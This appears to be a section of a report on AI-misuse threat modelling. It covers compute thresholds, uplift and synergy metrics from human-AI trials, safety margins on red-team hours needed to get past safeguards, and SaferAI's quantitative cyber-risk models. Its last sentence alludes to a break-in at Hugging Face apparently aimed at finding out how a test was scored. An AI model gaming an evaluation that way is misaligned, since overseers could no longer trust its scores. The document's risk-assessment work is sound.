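An attacker can do more with a dollar or a token with each new model, whereas a cryptographic operation in 2026 is much the same as one in 1996. About ten weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the same $10,000 would have bought 23 attempts by GPT-6 Astra. Earlier that summer, it would have bought attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded. A threat model that specifies a budget therefore also has to specify a date and a model, and testers have to repeat their work whenever a better model appears.

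Some rules are based on the computing power used to train a model instead of the computing power an attacker uses to run it. The Frontier Model Forum considers training compute the easiest threshold to measure but warns that more training doesn't always mean more risk. It suggests using training compute only to decide which models need a closer look, then comparing those models with a reference model whose abilities are already known.

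### Experts who work with AI

Another option is to give the human team the strongest AI available. Including the AI in the team makes the second step of the bounding argument, that the AI is no more capable than the team, more plausible, but doesn't guarantee it, because people can make an AI's work worse by overruling it when it is right.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a test that would reveal this. Some participants do a task without AI, others do it with AI, and the AI also does it alone. If H, HAI and AI are the three scores, then

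uplift = HAI / H

synergy = HAI / max(H, AI)

A synergy below 1 means that the people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In Anthropic's trial of virology protocols, biologists working with Mythos Preview avoided an average of 13.7 of the 18 critical failures, while the model alone avoided 14.0, a synergy of about 0.98. The model wrote only five protocols by itself, so the small gap may be chance, but the trial doesn't support the assumption that experts with AI must be the strongest adversary.

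The uplift ratio divides by zero when nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and take it as a warning that the AI has given people a new ability. With a small group, that may be a false alarm. If six people try without AI and all fail, their true chance of success could still be as high as 39%.

They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The laboratory trial with novices already showed that a fivefold increase is very unlikely for mid-2025 models. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people would attempt an attack, because even a doubling could be serious if thousands did.

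The main weakness of a team with AI is that it goes out of date quickly, because recruiting and testing people can take months and a new model may be out by then. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predicting a new model's uplift from its scores, and running a new trial only when the prediction is worrying. This would save a lot of time, but the relationship may be as weak as the one between the virology exam and the laboratory trial.

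### Adding a safety margin

An analyst could apply a safety margin to results from human testers, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry several times the load they expect. Suppose expert testers need 300 hours to get past a model's safeguards. With a tenfold margin, the developer would assume a real attacker needs only 30 hours and would make sure its monitoring could catch the attacker within that time.

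Cryptography has a good example of a margin that works. The AES-128 cipher encrypts data in ten rounds, and the improved attack Anthropic reported in July reaches only seven. Each further round makes an attack harder in a way cryptographers can study, so the three remaining rounds offer meaningful protection.

Nobody knows how to choose the equivalent number for an AI attacker. A factor of ten might be reasonable if the AI does what people do, only faster. It doesn't help if the AI can do something the people couldn't, because ten times a success rate of zero is still zero. Multiplying the ten professionals' scores by any margin would not have pointed the university to the old server that only ARTEMIS got into. Applying a margin is still better than using human results without adjustment, provided the developer explains how it chose the figure.

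### Modelling the whole risk

The methods so far ask whether an attacker could succeed. Quantitative risk modelling asks how much damage to expect, and keeps human attackers inside the calculation. For one kind of cyberattack,

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI could change any of the four factors. In this example, which uses invented figures, no factor doubles, but the expected damage nearly triples.

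| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 20 | 24 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $50 million | $137 million |

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, built for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The attackers come from RAND's scale and range from an amateur who sends fake invoices to a state spying operation. To calculate an attack's chance of success, the models multiply the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines.

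To estimate AI's effect, experts imagined an AI that could solve hacking exercises up to a certain difficulty and estimated how each factor would change. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, in which a ten-person gang holds a small company's data to ransom. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the work, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

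For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the part of five different experts. On the ransom scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than theirs, and their estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as its own. Its estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the risk considerably.

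In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. It seemed to reduce the damage from state spying and from ransom attacks on large companies, but Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' estimates, which had narrower ranges than the original ones. They advise against basing decisions on any of the exact figures.

The ransom scenario produced a more useful result about where attacks fail. Without AI, the gang was more likely to fail at gaining higher access rights on a machine than at moving to another one. With the AI of late 2025, moving between machines became the harder step. A company could use this to decide what to defend, even if the dollar total were badly wrong.

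The calculation's biggest weakness is that it treats the factors as independent and the defences as fixed. Under the cost rule for attackers, a higher chance of success makes more targets worth attacking, so the number of attempts should also rise. Companies that kept losing money would also improve their security. A commenter on SaferAI's account raised both points and suggested asking experts directly for the total damage. SaferAI replied that experts answer narrow questions more easily, and that experts asked a broad question might each imagine a different attack. It hopes to try both methods and compare them. That plan seems right, because the commenter's objection is strong against the total but does little to weaken the finding about which step is hardest.

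SaferAI modelled this work on a 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study's findings in 1979, but the study had correctly identified small faults as a major source of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with small faults. Reactor analysts had an advantage because a valve, unlike an adversary, doesn't change its behaviour when it is watched. Nobody has yet checked SaferAI's models against real incidents.

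Researchers have applied similar methods elsewhere. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using networks of linked probabilities to set limits on hacking risk. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) surveyed experts about self-spreading programs that destroy data. Their median estimate of the chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to help build such worms would become widely available. The experts were few, and they disagreed about which policies would reduce the risk.

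### Why people stay in the model

All of these methods need information about people. A budget of 100 million tokens per attempt is precise, but unlike a design basis threat, it gives a policymaker no idea who the attackers might be or what they want.

Physical work also still needs people. CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which AI models designed thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Expert researchers made and tested nearly 300 of them in a laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A threat model based only on computing power would have left out the researchers and laboratory work that the experiment depended on.

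Historical records show how often people attempt attacks and how much damage those attacks do, which no test of an AI can measure. A catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, according to a study by Matthew van der Merwe listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Such an attack may still be possible, but anyone who predicts one has to explain why it would be so much larger than past ones.

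The record of past attacks doesn't help analysts assess attacks that nobody has tried or motives that no human attacker has had. Murray and colleagues use the example of amateur hackers attacking the controls of a uranium plant. There have been no past attempts, so an analyst has to estimate the new number from scratch. As for motives, a list of reasons for breaking into Hugging Face written before July 2026 would probably not have included finding out how a test was scored.
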